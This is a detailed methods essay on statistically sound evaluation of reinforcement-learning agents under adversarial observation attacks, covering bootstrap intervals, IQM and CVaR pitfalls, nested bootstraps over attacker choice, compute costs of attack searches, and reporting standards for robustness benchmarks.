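A bootstrap only resamples existing runs, so it can't account for a kind of failure that none of them showed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) shows this with DQN, a standard algorithm, on a simple task called PuddleWorld. About 5% of runs did very badly, but the example's sample of ten runs included none of these, as happens about 60% of the time. The average was therefore too high, the runs looked too consistent, and four kinds of interval missed the true mean. A very cautious interval did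 contain it, but needed as many as 1,000 runs to distinguish DQN from another algorithm, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

The same problem would arise if one in 20 of the agents that a training method produces collapsed under attack. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents in 2021. With that many, there would be a 34% chance that none collapsed, and it would take 59 agents to reduce that chance to 5%.

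*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured how intervals shrink with more runs. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and it shrank little after that. But on two tasks the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to give similar results. On the hardest tasks the interval was still about ±30% with 20 runs, because some agents never learned a useful policy.

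Mean returns are especially unstable when each run has only two possible outcomes. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), an algorithm either solved a task with a return of about −130 or failed with exactly −200. The mean was −178.6 over three runs and −144.9 over ten, with two failures in each set.

Two studies tested bootstrap intervals on much larger collections of runs. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran eight algorithms on 14 simple tasks about 334,000 times each and treated the results as the algorithms' true performance. They then drew 1,000 simulated studies from those results at each of several sample sizes. When all tasks had equal weight, the 95% intervals became reliable only at about 100 runs per algorithm and task. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 or more, unless one was clearly ahead.

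The earlier study, *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), looked at how to combine results across tasks. Simple ratios don't work well because the winner can depend on which method is the reference. Suppose method A scores 1,000 and 4,000 on two robots, and method B scores 2,000 on both. If we divide each score by A's score on the same robot, B averages 1.25 and A averages 1. If we divide by B's scores instead, A averages 1.25 and B averages 1.

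The 2020 paper instead chooses the weights and reference methods through a mathematical game, so that no algorithm can win because of a convenient choice. The weights then depend on the measured scores and are uncertain too. The paper's method carries this uncertainty through to the final result. It starts with an interval for each score distribution, works out which weights are possible, and finds the lowest and highest total score consistent with both. The table compares this approach with the bootstrap:

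| Runs per algorithm and task | Bootstrap, failure rate | Bootstrap, differences found | Full propagation, failure rate | Full propagation, differences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.2% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 8.4% | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 5.7% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 6.9% | 83% | 0% | 33% |

The failure rate should be at most 5%. The best possible detection rate is 83%, because two of the algorithms were nearly equal. The bootstrap is somewhat overconfident at every sample size. Full propagation never failed, but it detected no differences with fewer than 10,000 runs. The paper recommends 1,000 to 10,000 runs and an intermediate method based on the t-distribution.

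These numbers differ greatly from the advice of Agarwal and colleagues, who found that bootstrap intervals work well with as few as ten runs. They pooled results from 26 games, so ten runs gave them 260 scores, and the IQM reduced the influence of extreme ones. Tables of attacked returns usually cover three or four robots and report each separately. This is closer to the PuddleWorld example, so ten agents per method give only a rough interval.

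A standard formula gives a first estimate of the number needed. To detect a true difference Δ between two methods, when the standard deviation between agents is σ, each method needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

agents. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, the run-to-run standard deviation is about 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs per method, and a gain of 2 points takes 99.

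The gap between SA-PPO and feedforward ATLA on Walker2d in 2021 was 695 points. Confirming a gap of that size would take about 9 agents per method if σ is 500, and 21 if it is 800. The formula assumes roughly normal results, so a method with occasional collapses needs more agents.

Extra runs with the same settings also do not test the effect of other choices. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that which algorithm appeared best depended on the metric, the data and the amount of tuning.

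### What the interquartile mean does to attacked episodes

Andam and colleagues took the interquartile mean (IQM) from Agarwal and colleagues but applied it to different data, namely 1,000 episodes of one selected agent. The IQM therefore drops the worst 250 episodes, which are the ones a robustness test is meant to find.

In the two-outcome model, the mean rises steadily from the low return $L$ to the high return $H$ as the survival probability $p$ grows, but the IQM does not:

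$$\text{IQM}=\begin{cases}L & p\le 0.25\\ L+(2p-0.5)(H-L) & 0.25<p<0.75\\ H & p\ge 0.75\end{cases}$$

If a Hopper agent earns 3,700 in episodes it survives and 600 in episodes where it falls, its interquartile mean (IQM) is 3,700 whether it survives every episode or only three in four. Its mean drops from 3,700 to 2,925.

The error can also make an agent look worse than it is. On Walker2d under RS, Andam and colleagues report an IQM of 184.9 for WocaR-RL, with a standard deviation of 1,907. The agent's clean return is 6,403. The two-outcome model allows a rough reconstruction:

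1. The IQM is very low, so at least the middle half of the episodes must have failed. Take 185 as the return of a failed episode.
2. Suppose that surviving episodes earn the clean return. The gap between the two outcomes is then about 6,218.
3. The standard deviation is the gap times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so $p(1-p)=(1907/6218)^2\approx0.094$.
4. This gives $p\approx10.5\%$. The other solution, 89.5%, would put the IQM near 6,400.
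5. The mean is then $185+0.105\times6218\approx840$.

Roughly one episode in ten probably survived, and the mean was more than four times the IQM. If the surviving episodes earned less than the clean return, there must have been more of them. At the limit of 25%, they would have earned about 4,590 each, and the mean would have been about 1,290.

An IQM of 185 also isn't an upper estimate of the worst-case return, which is a mean and could be higher.

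The same reconstruction suggests that using the IQM affects which method ranks first on Walker2d. The next table assumes that failed episodes earn a return of 200 and all others earn the published IQM.

| Agent and attack | Published IQM ± standard deviation | Failed episodes, reconstructed | Mean, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaC-Radial, RS | 4,849 ± 2,002 | 25% | 3,710 |
| RaC-Radial, SA-RL | 4,845 ± 1,791 | 18% | 4,000 |
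| RaC-Radial, PA-AD | 4,644 ± 1,333 | 10% | 4,200 |
| WocaR-RL + SA, RS | 4,444 ± 842 | 4% | 4,270 |

By IQM, PA-AD is the strongest attack on RaC-Radial, and RaC-Radial leads WocaR-RL + SA by 200 points. By reconstructed mean, RS is the strongest attack, and RaC-Radial trails WocaR-RL + SA by about 560. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but if completed episodes also varied and only 20% failed under RS, RaC-Radial's mean would still be lower than WocaR-RL + SA's, at about 3,920. A spread of 2,002 around 4,849 is hard to explain without a large group of bad episodes, because RaC-Radial's clean return is 5,585, so returns above 4,849 can't account for most of the spread.

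The IQM can hide failed training runs in the same way. *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, describes a method that collapsed in some runs on the two hardest mazes. The method ranked second by IQM but fifth by median.

Patterson and colleagues warn against using the IQM to reduce the number of runs on a single task. In their tests, some DQN agents flew off the screen in a landing task or learned to jump straight off a cliff. Dropping these agents would have hidden a real weakness of the algorithm. Jordan and colleagues chose the mean in their 2024 paper for a similar reason, since it includes the lower tail. Patterson and colleagues find the IQM more useful across collections of tasks, where a few trivial or impossible games can dominate an average.

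### Six summaries of the same episodes

Consider three invented agents, each with 20 episodes under its strongest attack:

- **Agent A** falls four times, with returns of 200, 300, 400 and 500, and earns 3,600 in the other 16 episodes.
- **Agent B** never falls. It earns 2,800 five times, 3,000 ten times and 3,200 five times.
- **Agent C** falls 17 times with a return of 300 and earns 3,600 in the other three episodes.

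| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2,950 | 3,000 | 795 |
| Median | 3,600 | 3,000 | 300 |
| IQM | 3,600 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Failure rate (return below 1,000) | 20% | 0% | 85% |
| Average of worst 10% | 250 | 2,800 | 300 |
| Average shortfall below 3,000 | 530 | 50 | 2,295 |

A's median and IQM are both 600 points higher than B's. The means are almost equal, and B is better in the last three rows. A's episodes beat B's in 80% of all possible pairs, so A would also be better by probability of improvement, which ignores the size of each win or loss.

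The average of the worst 10% of episodes ranks C above A, although C falls more than four times as often. Once at least 10% of episodes fail, this average only measures how bad the failures are, and further failures don't change it. It works best for agents that rarely fail, and a failure rate should accompany it.

Researchers call this average the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For $N$ returns in ascending order and a fraction $\alpha$ that gives a whole number of episodes, it is

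$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha N}R_{(i)}$$

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) uses the worst 20% of runs and reports the share of runs above a threshold. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies CVaR to repeated tests of a fixed policy, which is closer to testing an agent under attack.

Tail averages need many episodes. Suppose a Hopper falls in 5% of episodes. In a test of 50 episodes, the worst 10% is five episodes, and one extra fall lowers their average by 620 points and the overall mean by 62. The tail average is therefore about ten times as uncertain as the mean.

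The last row of the table adapts the optimality gap, another measure from Agarwal and colleagues. It measures how far episodes fall short of a target, and returns above the target don't reduce it. Unlike CVaR, it keeps rising as failures become more common. The gap depends on the target, so researchers should set the target before they see the results.

A failure rate also needs a confidence interval, even when the rate is zero. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions. When none of 50 runs succeeded, the 95% interval for the success rate ran from 0% to 7.1%. By the same formula, an agent with no falls in 50 attacked episodes could still have a true failure rate of about 7%. With no falls in 1,000 episodes, the upper limit is about 0.4%.

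The usual mean ± standard deviation is a poor substitute for these figures. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a case in which 30% of PPO runs failed with a score near zero, but the range within one standard deviation of the mean did not include zero. In the two-outcome model, this happens whenever fewer than half of the runs fail. If 30% of runs score 0 and the rest score 100, the range is 24 to 116, which excludes every failure and extends beyond the highest score. The paper proposes a range between two percentiles instead.

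A performance profile of the episodes removes the need to choose one summary statistic. Agent A's curve starts at 100%, falls to 80% between returns of 200 and 500, stays flat until 3,600 and then drops to zero. The height of the flat part is the survival rate. The curve crosses 50% at the median, and the area under it is the mean if no return is negative. On Ant and HalfCheetah, where returns can be negative, the mean is the lowest return plus the area under the curve from that return upward.

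### A bootstrap that repeats the choice of attacker

An interval for a training method has to reflect differences between agents as well as episodes, and it should account for the possibility that different episodes might have made another attacker look strongest. A nested bootstrap can do both. It needs several agents per method, a set of attackers trained against each agent, and two separate sets of episodes for every attacker, one for choosing the strongest attacker and one for scoring it.

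1. Draw as many agents as the study trained, at random and with replacement. Some agents will appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn agent and each of its attackers, redraw the first set of episodes with replacement and calculate the average return.
3. Choose the attacker with the lowest average.
4. Redraw that attacker's second set of episodes and calculate the average. This is the agent's attacked return in this round.
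5. Average the attacked returns of all drawn agents.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

If all attackers were tested from the same starting positions, step 2 should resample the positions and keep all attackers' episodes from each position together. Resampling each attacker's episodes separately would lose the correlation between attackers.

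The bootstrap should not resample the attackers. Resampling a large set of attackers leaves out the strongest one about 37% of the time, which makes the search look weaker than it was. The interval still reflects randomness in attacker training through step 1, because a separate search was run against each agent.

Patterson and colleagues use a similar idea for tuning. They resample the runs for every candidate setting, pick the best setting again each time, and record its score. Researchers who report the best of several settings or agents can repeat that selection in each resample, if they have kept the results of the rejected candidates.

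The bootstrap can't make up for a small number of agents. With only one agent, step 1 draws the same agent every time, so the interval leaves out all variation between training runs. Suppose instead that three agents have attacked returns of 900, 2,400 and 3,000, and ignore variation between episodes. The chance of drawing the lowest agent all three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, and the chance is the same for the highest. The 95% interval therefore runs from 900 to 3,000, the lowest and highest results. A t-interval, which allows for the uncertainty of a standard deviation estimated from three values, runs from about −590 to 4,790.

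The interval describes what the same attack search would find on new agents of the same kind. It doesn't account for attacks that nobody tried, so a narrow interval around 3,000 is compatible with a worst-case return of 500.

A smaller, opposite flaw makes the interval slightly too wide. The agents' measured averages already differ partly because of noise from episodes, and redrawing the episodes adds that noise again. The effect is small with hundreds of scoring episodes per agent.

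### An interval on the difference

Comparing two methods means running the nested bootstrap for both, subtracting the second method's average from the first's in each round, and taking the middle 95% of the differences. If the interval runs from 150 to 1,100, the first method is probably better, though its advantage could be small or large. If it runs from −300 to 900, the data don't show which method is better, but they make a large disadvantage for the first unlikely.

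Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a weaker test than computing an interval on the difference. If one method scores 3,000 ± 400 and the other 2,400 ± 400, where ± marks a 95% interval, the intervals overlap between 2,600 and 2,800. But the difference is 600 ± √(400² + 400²) ≈ 600 ± 566, so its interval runs from 34 to 1,166 and excludes zero.

Pairing runs by seed can narrow this interval further. In *Temporal-Causal Inference*, all methods share 50 training seeds, and each comparison averages the 50 differences between runs with the same seed. If a seed lowers both methods' scores, much of that effect cancels out in the difference. The bootstrap then has to resample pairs instead of resampling each method's runs separately.

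Using the same seed for two robust training methods may bring little benefit, because the methods soon take different actions and collect different data, so their final agents may have little in common. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate random seeds for the agent and the environment, so that both methods at least have the same starting positions. Sharing starting positions in the final test is easy and harmless, but it reduces only the variation between episodes.

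A table of eight methods has 28 pairs of methods to compare per robot. Even if all eight were equally good, 95% intervals would show 1.4 false differences on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With 28 comparisons, this makes each interval about 1.6 times as wide. A study that names one comparison in advance, such as its new method against the strongest existing one, doesn't need the correction and can detect a smaller difference with the same number of agents.

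## What procedure makes a comparison trustworthy, and what does it cost?

A trustworthy comparison tests several agents per method, searches equally hard for attacks on each agent, and follows rules the researchers wrote down before seeing any results. Training attackers takes most of the computing time. The search that Andam and colleagues ran in 2026 would take about 330,000 CPU-hours with ten agents for each of eight methods on three robots (one CPU-hour is one processor core running for an hour). A staged search could compare the same methods in about 23,000 CPU-hours, but it would miss some of the strongest attacks.

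### The steps in order

1. Fix the task versions, the perturbation budgets, the normalisation of observations and what the attacker knows. Otherwise two papers can use the same task name and the same ε for different problems.
2. Tune every method equally, then train several new agents with the chosen settings. This stops a method from winning through a larger search or a lucky run.
3. Decide which agents the table will include before attacking any of them. A rule made up afterwards can favour the researchers' own method.
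4. Run the attacks on an undefended agent. If they can't break it, a high return from a defended agent means little.
5. Give every agent the same attacker search. A harder search on rival methods makes them look more fragile.
6. Repeat part of the search with larger budgets and longer training. If the extra effort does much more damage, the original search was too weak.
7. Score the chosen attacker on fresh episodes, which removes the selection error.
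8. Report the clean return, the return under every attack and the minimum, with an interval on the difference between methods. The minimum alone can hide a failed attack or a near tie.
9. Release the agents, the attackers and the return of every episode. Other researchers can then add new attacks to the old results.

Normalisation in step 1 is easy to overlook. The standard deviations that scale ε usually come from the data each agent collects in training. A slow robot produces a narrower range of joint speeds than a fast one, so the same ε allows a smaller physical error. If the standard deviation of a joint's speed is 2 radians per second for one agent and 4 for another, an ε of 0.075 permits errors of 0.15 and 0.30 radians per second. Researchers can use one set of standard deviations for all agents, or at least publish each agent's. They should also freeze these values before the test,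 because attacked observations would otherwise change them.

For step 2, Patterson and colleagues recommend running each setting several times, and widening the range if the best setting lies at its edge. The comparison then uses a second set of runs with only the chosen settings. A method with a larger grid has more chances to score well by luck. If each agent's networks share one learning rate, the 2026 grids from Andam and colleagues contain 24 settings for SA-PPO, 24 for RADIAL, 36 for WocaR-RL and 48 for the RaC methods, before counting the three tolerance values for RaC-SA and RaC-Radial. Retraining the chosen settings with new seeds removes the advantage due to luck but keeps any real gain from better settings.

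Patterson and colleagues warn against dropping agents that learn badly. They say animal researchers sometimes exclude rats that repeatedly fail a maze because they know of genes that cause such failures, but reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable knowledge to justify excluding a bad run.

### What transfers from tests of image classifiers

Researchers who test image classifiers ran into many of these problems earlier. In their field, an attack changes a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them. Nearly all the original papers already included adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten another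 defence without adapting it to the new one.

One of the thirteen defences keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network. A tiny change to the image then changes which values are kept, so the gradient no longer points towards a harmful image. Harmful images still exist, but an ordinary gradient attack can't find them. RS and PA-AD could fail in the same way, because both use gradients through the agent's network. SA-RL doesn't need those gradients, so it is a useful check on their results.

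For classifiers, a gradient-free attack should almost never beat one that uses gradients, and when it does, the defence is probably masking its gradients. This rule is less reliable in continuous control, where SA-RL, which is gradient-free, can beat the gradient-based RS because it plans ahead. A large win over PA-AD is stronger evidence of masking, since PA-AD uses gradients and also plans ahead, although poor training of PA-AD's director could also explain it.

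Training a new attacker for each agent already adapts the attack somewhat, but Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied. They conclude that researchers can't automate adaptive attacks. This seems to conflict with giving every agent the same search. One solution is to let researchers design a special attack for any agent, provided they spend similar effort on each method and try every new attack on all the agents. For example, if an agent filters its observations, the attacker should train against the agent and filter together.

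Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, list checks that can expose a weak attack. Several work for robots with small changes:

- The damage should grow with the budget. With a very large budget the attacker can show a Hopper almost any observation, so the robot should fall almost at once. If it doesn't, either the attack is faulty or the agent ignores its observations.
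- Doubling the effort should barely help. For classifiers, this means twice as many gradient steps per picture. For learned attackers, it means training for 4 million steps instead of 2 million. Retraining the best ten SA-RL and ten PA-AD attackers in this way would take roughly 24 CPU-hours per agent at the 2026 speeds.
- A trained attack should beat random noise. Noise is no substitute for it, however. If a system fails once in a billion random tries, a million tries have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.
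- A comparison should use the lowest result anyone has found for an older defence. The 2021 SA-PPO agent on Ant, for instance, should appear with its return under PA-AD.

Another recommendation from Carlini and colleagues, to count a picture as a failure if any attack succeeds on it, doesn't transfer to robots. It is fair for pictures because an attacker with a copy of the classifier can try every attack and submit the picture that works. Taking the lowest return across attacks for each episode would assume that a robot's attacker knew in advance which attack would work best.

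Carlini and colleagues warn that an ineffective defence could pass every check on their list, while some of the strongest known defences don't. They also argue for releasing trained models, because researchers in an earlier review of classifier defences spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them.

### What the full search costs

Andam and colleagues published the computing time for attacking one agent on one robot. The last column below shows the total divided by the number of attackers.

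| Attack | Attackers | CPU-hours | Minutes per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS | 432 | 172 | 24 |
| SA-RL | 600 | 275 | 28 |
| PA-AD | 1,296 | 935 | 43 |
| All three | 2,328 | 1,382 | 36 |

Running the attacks on one reported agent for each of eight methods on each of three robots takes 33,168 CPU-hours, or about three weeks on a 64-core machine. This excludes the training sweeps and the attacks that helped choose the agents. Training one agent takes only two to three hours.

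Using ten agents per method would increase the computing time to 13,820 CPU-hours per method and robot, or 331,680 CPU-hours in total, which would take the same machine about seven months.

Testing every attacker on fewer episodes would save some of this time. A test of 1,000 full episodes takes a million simulator steps, half as many as training an SA-RL or PA-AD attacker. If the published hours include these tests, choosing the attacker with 50 episodes per candidate and then testing only the chosen one on 1,000 new episodes could save up to about a third of the time.

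Dropping PA-AD would save two thirds of the hours and would not have changed any ranks in the 2026 results. But PA-AD revealed large overestimates in the 2021 results, and researchers can't know beforehand whether dropping it would hide similar ones, so running fewer PA-AD attackers is safer than running none.

A better way to save compute when comparing methods is to test more agents with fewer attackers each. Ten agents with 233 attackers each take about as much compute as one agent with 2,328, and the uncertainty from training runs falls by more than two thirds. However, the search is less likely to find the strongest attacks, so it overestimates the agent's worst-case return. If the agent's average return varies across attackers with a standard deviation of 500 points, the best of 233 attackers leaves it about 340 points more than the best of 2,328 would. Much of that overestimate cancels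 out in the difference between two methods, provided it is similar for both.

### A cheaper search in stages

The following design spends the time in stages:

1. For each robot, train eleven agents per method and set one aside as a pilot agent.
2. Attack the pilot agent once with each of the 776 settings in the 2026 grids. This takes about 461 CPU-hours.
3. For each attack family, take the four settings that did most damage to each method's pilot agent. With eight methods, this gives up to 32 settings per family, or 96 in total.
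4. Train one new attacker with each of these settings against each of the other ten agents, at about 50 CPU-hours per agent.
5. Score the strongest attacker against each agent on fresh episodes.

Researchers test every agent against the same 96 attack settings, including some that worked well against its own method. This takes about 965 CPU-hours per method and robot, plus a little more for the final scoring. For each robot, they could also run the full search on the median agent from each of the two leading methods. The table compares the total compute.

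| Design | Agents per method and robot | Attackers per agent | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 search, 8 methods, 3 robots | 1 | 2,328 | 33,168 |
| Same search with ten agents | 10 | 2,328 | 331,680 |
| Staged search | 10 | 96 | 23,200 |
| Staged search plus full search on six agents | 10 | 96 or 2,328 | 31,500 |
| Two methods, 3 robots, no pilot | 5 | 96 | 1,500 |

The procedure in the last row suits a small laboratory comparing a new method with the strongest competing method, using settings from earlier studies. It takes little more compute than the full search on a single agent.

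The staged search gives up some chance of finding rare attacks. If a share $p$ of attackers can break an agent, a random set of $b$ attackers includes at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-p)^b$$

If each attacker has a $p=1\%$ chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 62% with 96 attackers and nearly 100% with 2,328. If the pilot raises $p$ to 5%, the chance with 96 attackers rises to 99%. That improvement depends on whether settings that break one agent also break others from the same method. A full search on a second agent from one or two methods would test this.

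*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related approach for agents that learn a model of their environment (a world model). Its search starts with settings that worked on similar tasks, tries new ones in short tests, and then runs the most promising for more episodes. The study tested all search methods on the same agents with the same evaluation budget. Across 20 simulated control tasks, the average normalised loss of reward was 0.319 with a baseline search and 0.682 with the *WMAttack* search.

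Two features of this search would have to change before it could be used for a robustness table. It can choose the perturbation budget itself, so an attack may do more damage only because its budget is larger. It also penalizes attacks for long running times and variable returns. An attack that makes a robot fall in half its episodes has highly variable returns, so the search could rank it below a weaker attack with steadier returns.

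### Shared benchmarks from 2026

A shared benchmark could carry out several of these steps for everyone. Image classifiers have well-known ones such as RobustBench, but Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) argue in *RoAd-RL* that reinforcement learning has no widely used equivalent, and they offer a software library and a first set of results. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind SA-PPO) tests agents that learn world models from camera images.

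| | RoAd-RL | ARB4WM |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | a lunar lander and highway driving | 20 tasks in robot manipulation and control |
| Agents | DQN, PPO and SAC | four versions of Dreamer |
| Attacks | FGSM, PGD and JSMA | random noise and five gradient attacks, each with one or ten steps |
| Attackers trained over whole episodes | none | none |
| Test runs | 3 seeds × 40 episodes per budget | 20 |
| Attacks adapted to a defence | no | yes, in a separate experiment |
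| Main score | area under the budget curve, divided by the agent's own clean score | area under the budget curve, divided by a fixed number |
| Minimum over attacks | no | no, but a count of which attack was strongest |
| Intervals in the main table | none | none |

FGSM moves the whole observation in one gradient step, PGD takes several smaller steps, and JSMA changes only the most influential values. Like MAD, all three plan one time step at a time. Neither benchmark includes the learned attacks that did most of the damage on Hopper and Ant. Both benchmarks release code, and they meet step 1 and part of step 8. But their seeds vary the test episodes, not the training of the agents, so they don't measure how much a method's results vary between training runs.

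RoAd-RL also fails one of the checks for classifiers, that an attack with several steps should do more damage than one with a single step. On the lunar lander, the DQN agent keeps 79% of its clean score under FGSM, which takes one step, but 85% under PGD, which takes ten. Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single step is enough to change the agent's decision. The step size may be a better explanation. Each PGD step is ε/10, so if PGD starts at the true observation, a value reaches its limit only if the gradient keeps the same sign at all ten steps, whereas FGSM reaches the limit in one step. Running PGD with larger steps would show whether this is the cause.

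Other results show the problems with dividing by an agent's own clean score. The PPO agent on the lunar lander scores between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, which the paper rightly attributes to a policy that is hardly better than random. On the highway, the PPO agent scores exactly 1.000 under every attack with every defence in the table, as would an agent that ignores its observations.

The area under the curve can also hide a collapse in return. With the budgets in RoAd-RL, an agent that keeps its full return up to ε = 0.025 and gets zero return at 0.05 still scores 0.75.

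ARB4WM divides returns by the same number for every agent, so a low clean score can't make a weak agent look more robust. Its averages, however, include results under random noise as well as attacks. The R2-Dreamer agent averages 0.612 on the manipulation tasks, but only 0.560 without the noise results and 0.468 under its strongest attack. The strongest attack varied across the 80 combinations of agent and task. An attack that lowers the agent's estimate of future reward was strongest in 32, and one that makes the agent's actions more random was strongest in 28.

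The optimisation in ARB4WM may also be too weak. Its ten-step attacks use the same small steps as PGD in RoAd-RL. The published algorithm starts at the true image, where two of the five attacks have a gradient of zero unless random sampling inside the agent makes it nonzero. These two attacks, which maximise the change in the agent's actions and in its internal state, were strongest in only 16 of the 80 combinations. A random starting point, which Carlini and colleagues recommend trying, would show whether they are really weaker.

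The most useful experiment in ARB4WM tests image filters as defences. Compressing the image or smoothing it with a median filter restored part of the performance lost to attacks designed without accounting for the filter, but much of that benefit disappeared when the attacks were designed to account for it. RoAd-RL tests its defences only against attacks designed for the undefended policy. Averaging recent observations raised the SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, but an attacker who knew about the averaging might have removed that gain.

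### What to report

The minimal version below suits a comparison of two methods on a small computing budget. The full version suits a paper that ranks many methods or claims a new best result.

| Item | Minimal version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | names, versions and episode length | the same, plus the exact software environment |
| Attacker | ε and what the attacker can see | the same, plus returns at several budgets |
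| Normalisation | method, and whether the values stay fixed in the test | the mean and standard deviation of every observed value |
| Tuning | number of settings and runs per method | all results of the sweep |
| Agents | five new agents per method, all included | ten or more, with the number based on a pilot estimate of their spread |
| Search | families, settings, seeds and training steps, identical for all agents | the same, plus special attacks tried on every agent and a curve of return against search size |
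| Checks | random noise, and the same search on an undefended agent | the same, plus longer attacker training and a very large budget |
| Scoring | 50 episodes to choose the attacker, 1,000 fresh ones to score it | the same for the best attacker of each family |
| Returns | mean clean return, mean under each attack, and mean of each agent's minimum | the same for every agent, with failure rates and the distribution over episodes |
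| Uncertainty | spread between agents, and an interval on the difference between methods | an interval that repeats the choice of attacker, with a correction for multiple comparisons |
| Cost | total CPU-hours | CPU-hours for tuning, training and each attack family |
| Release | agents, strongest attackers and per-episode returns | all attackers, rejected agents and code that rebuilds the table |
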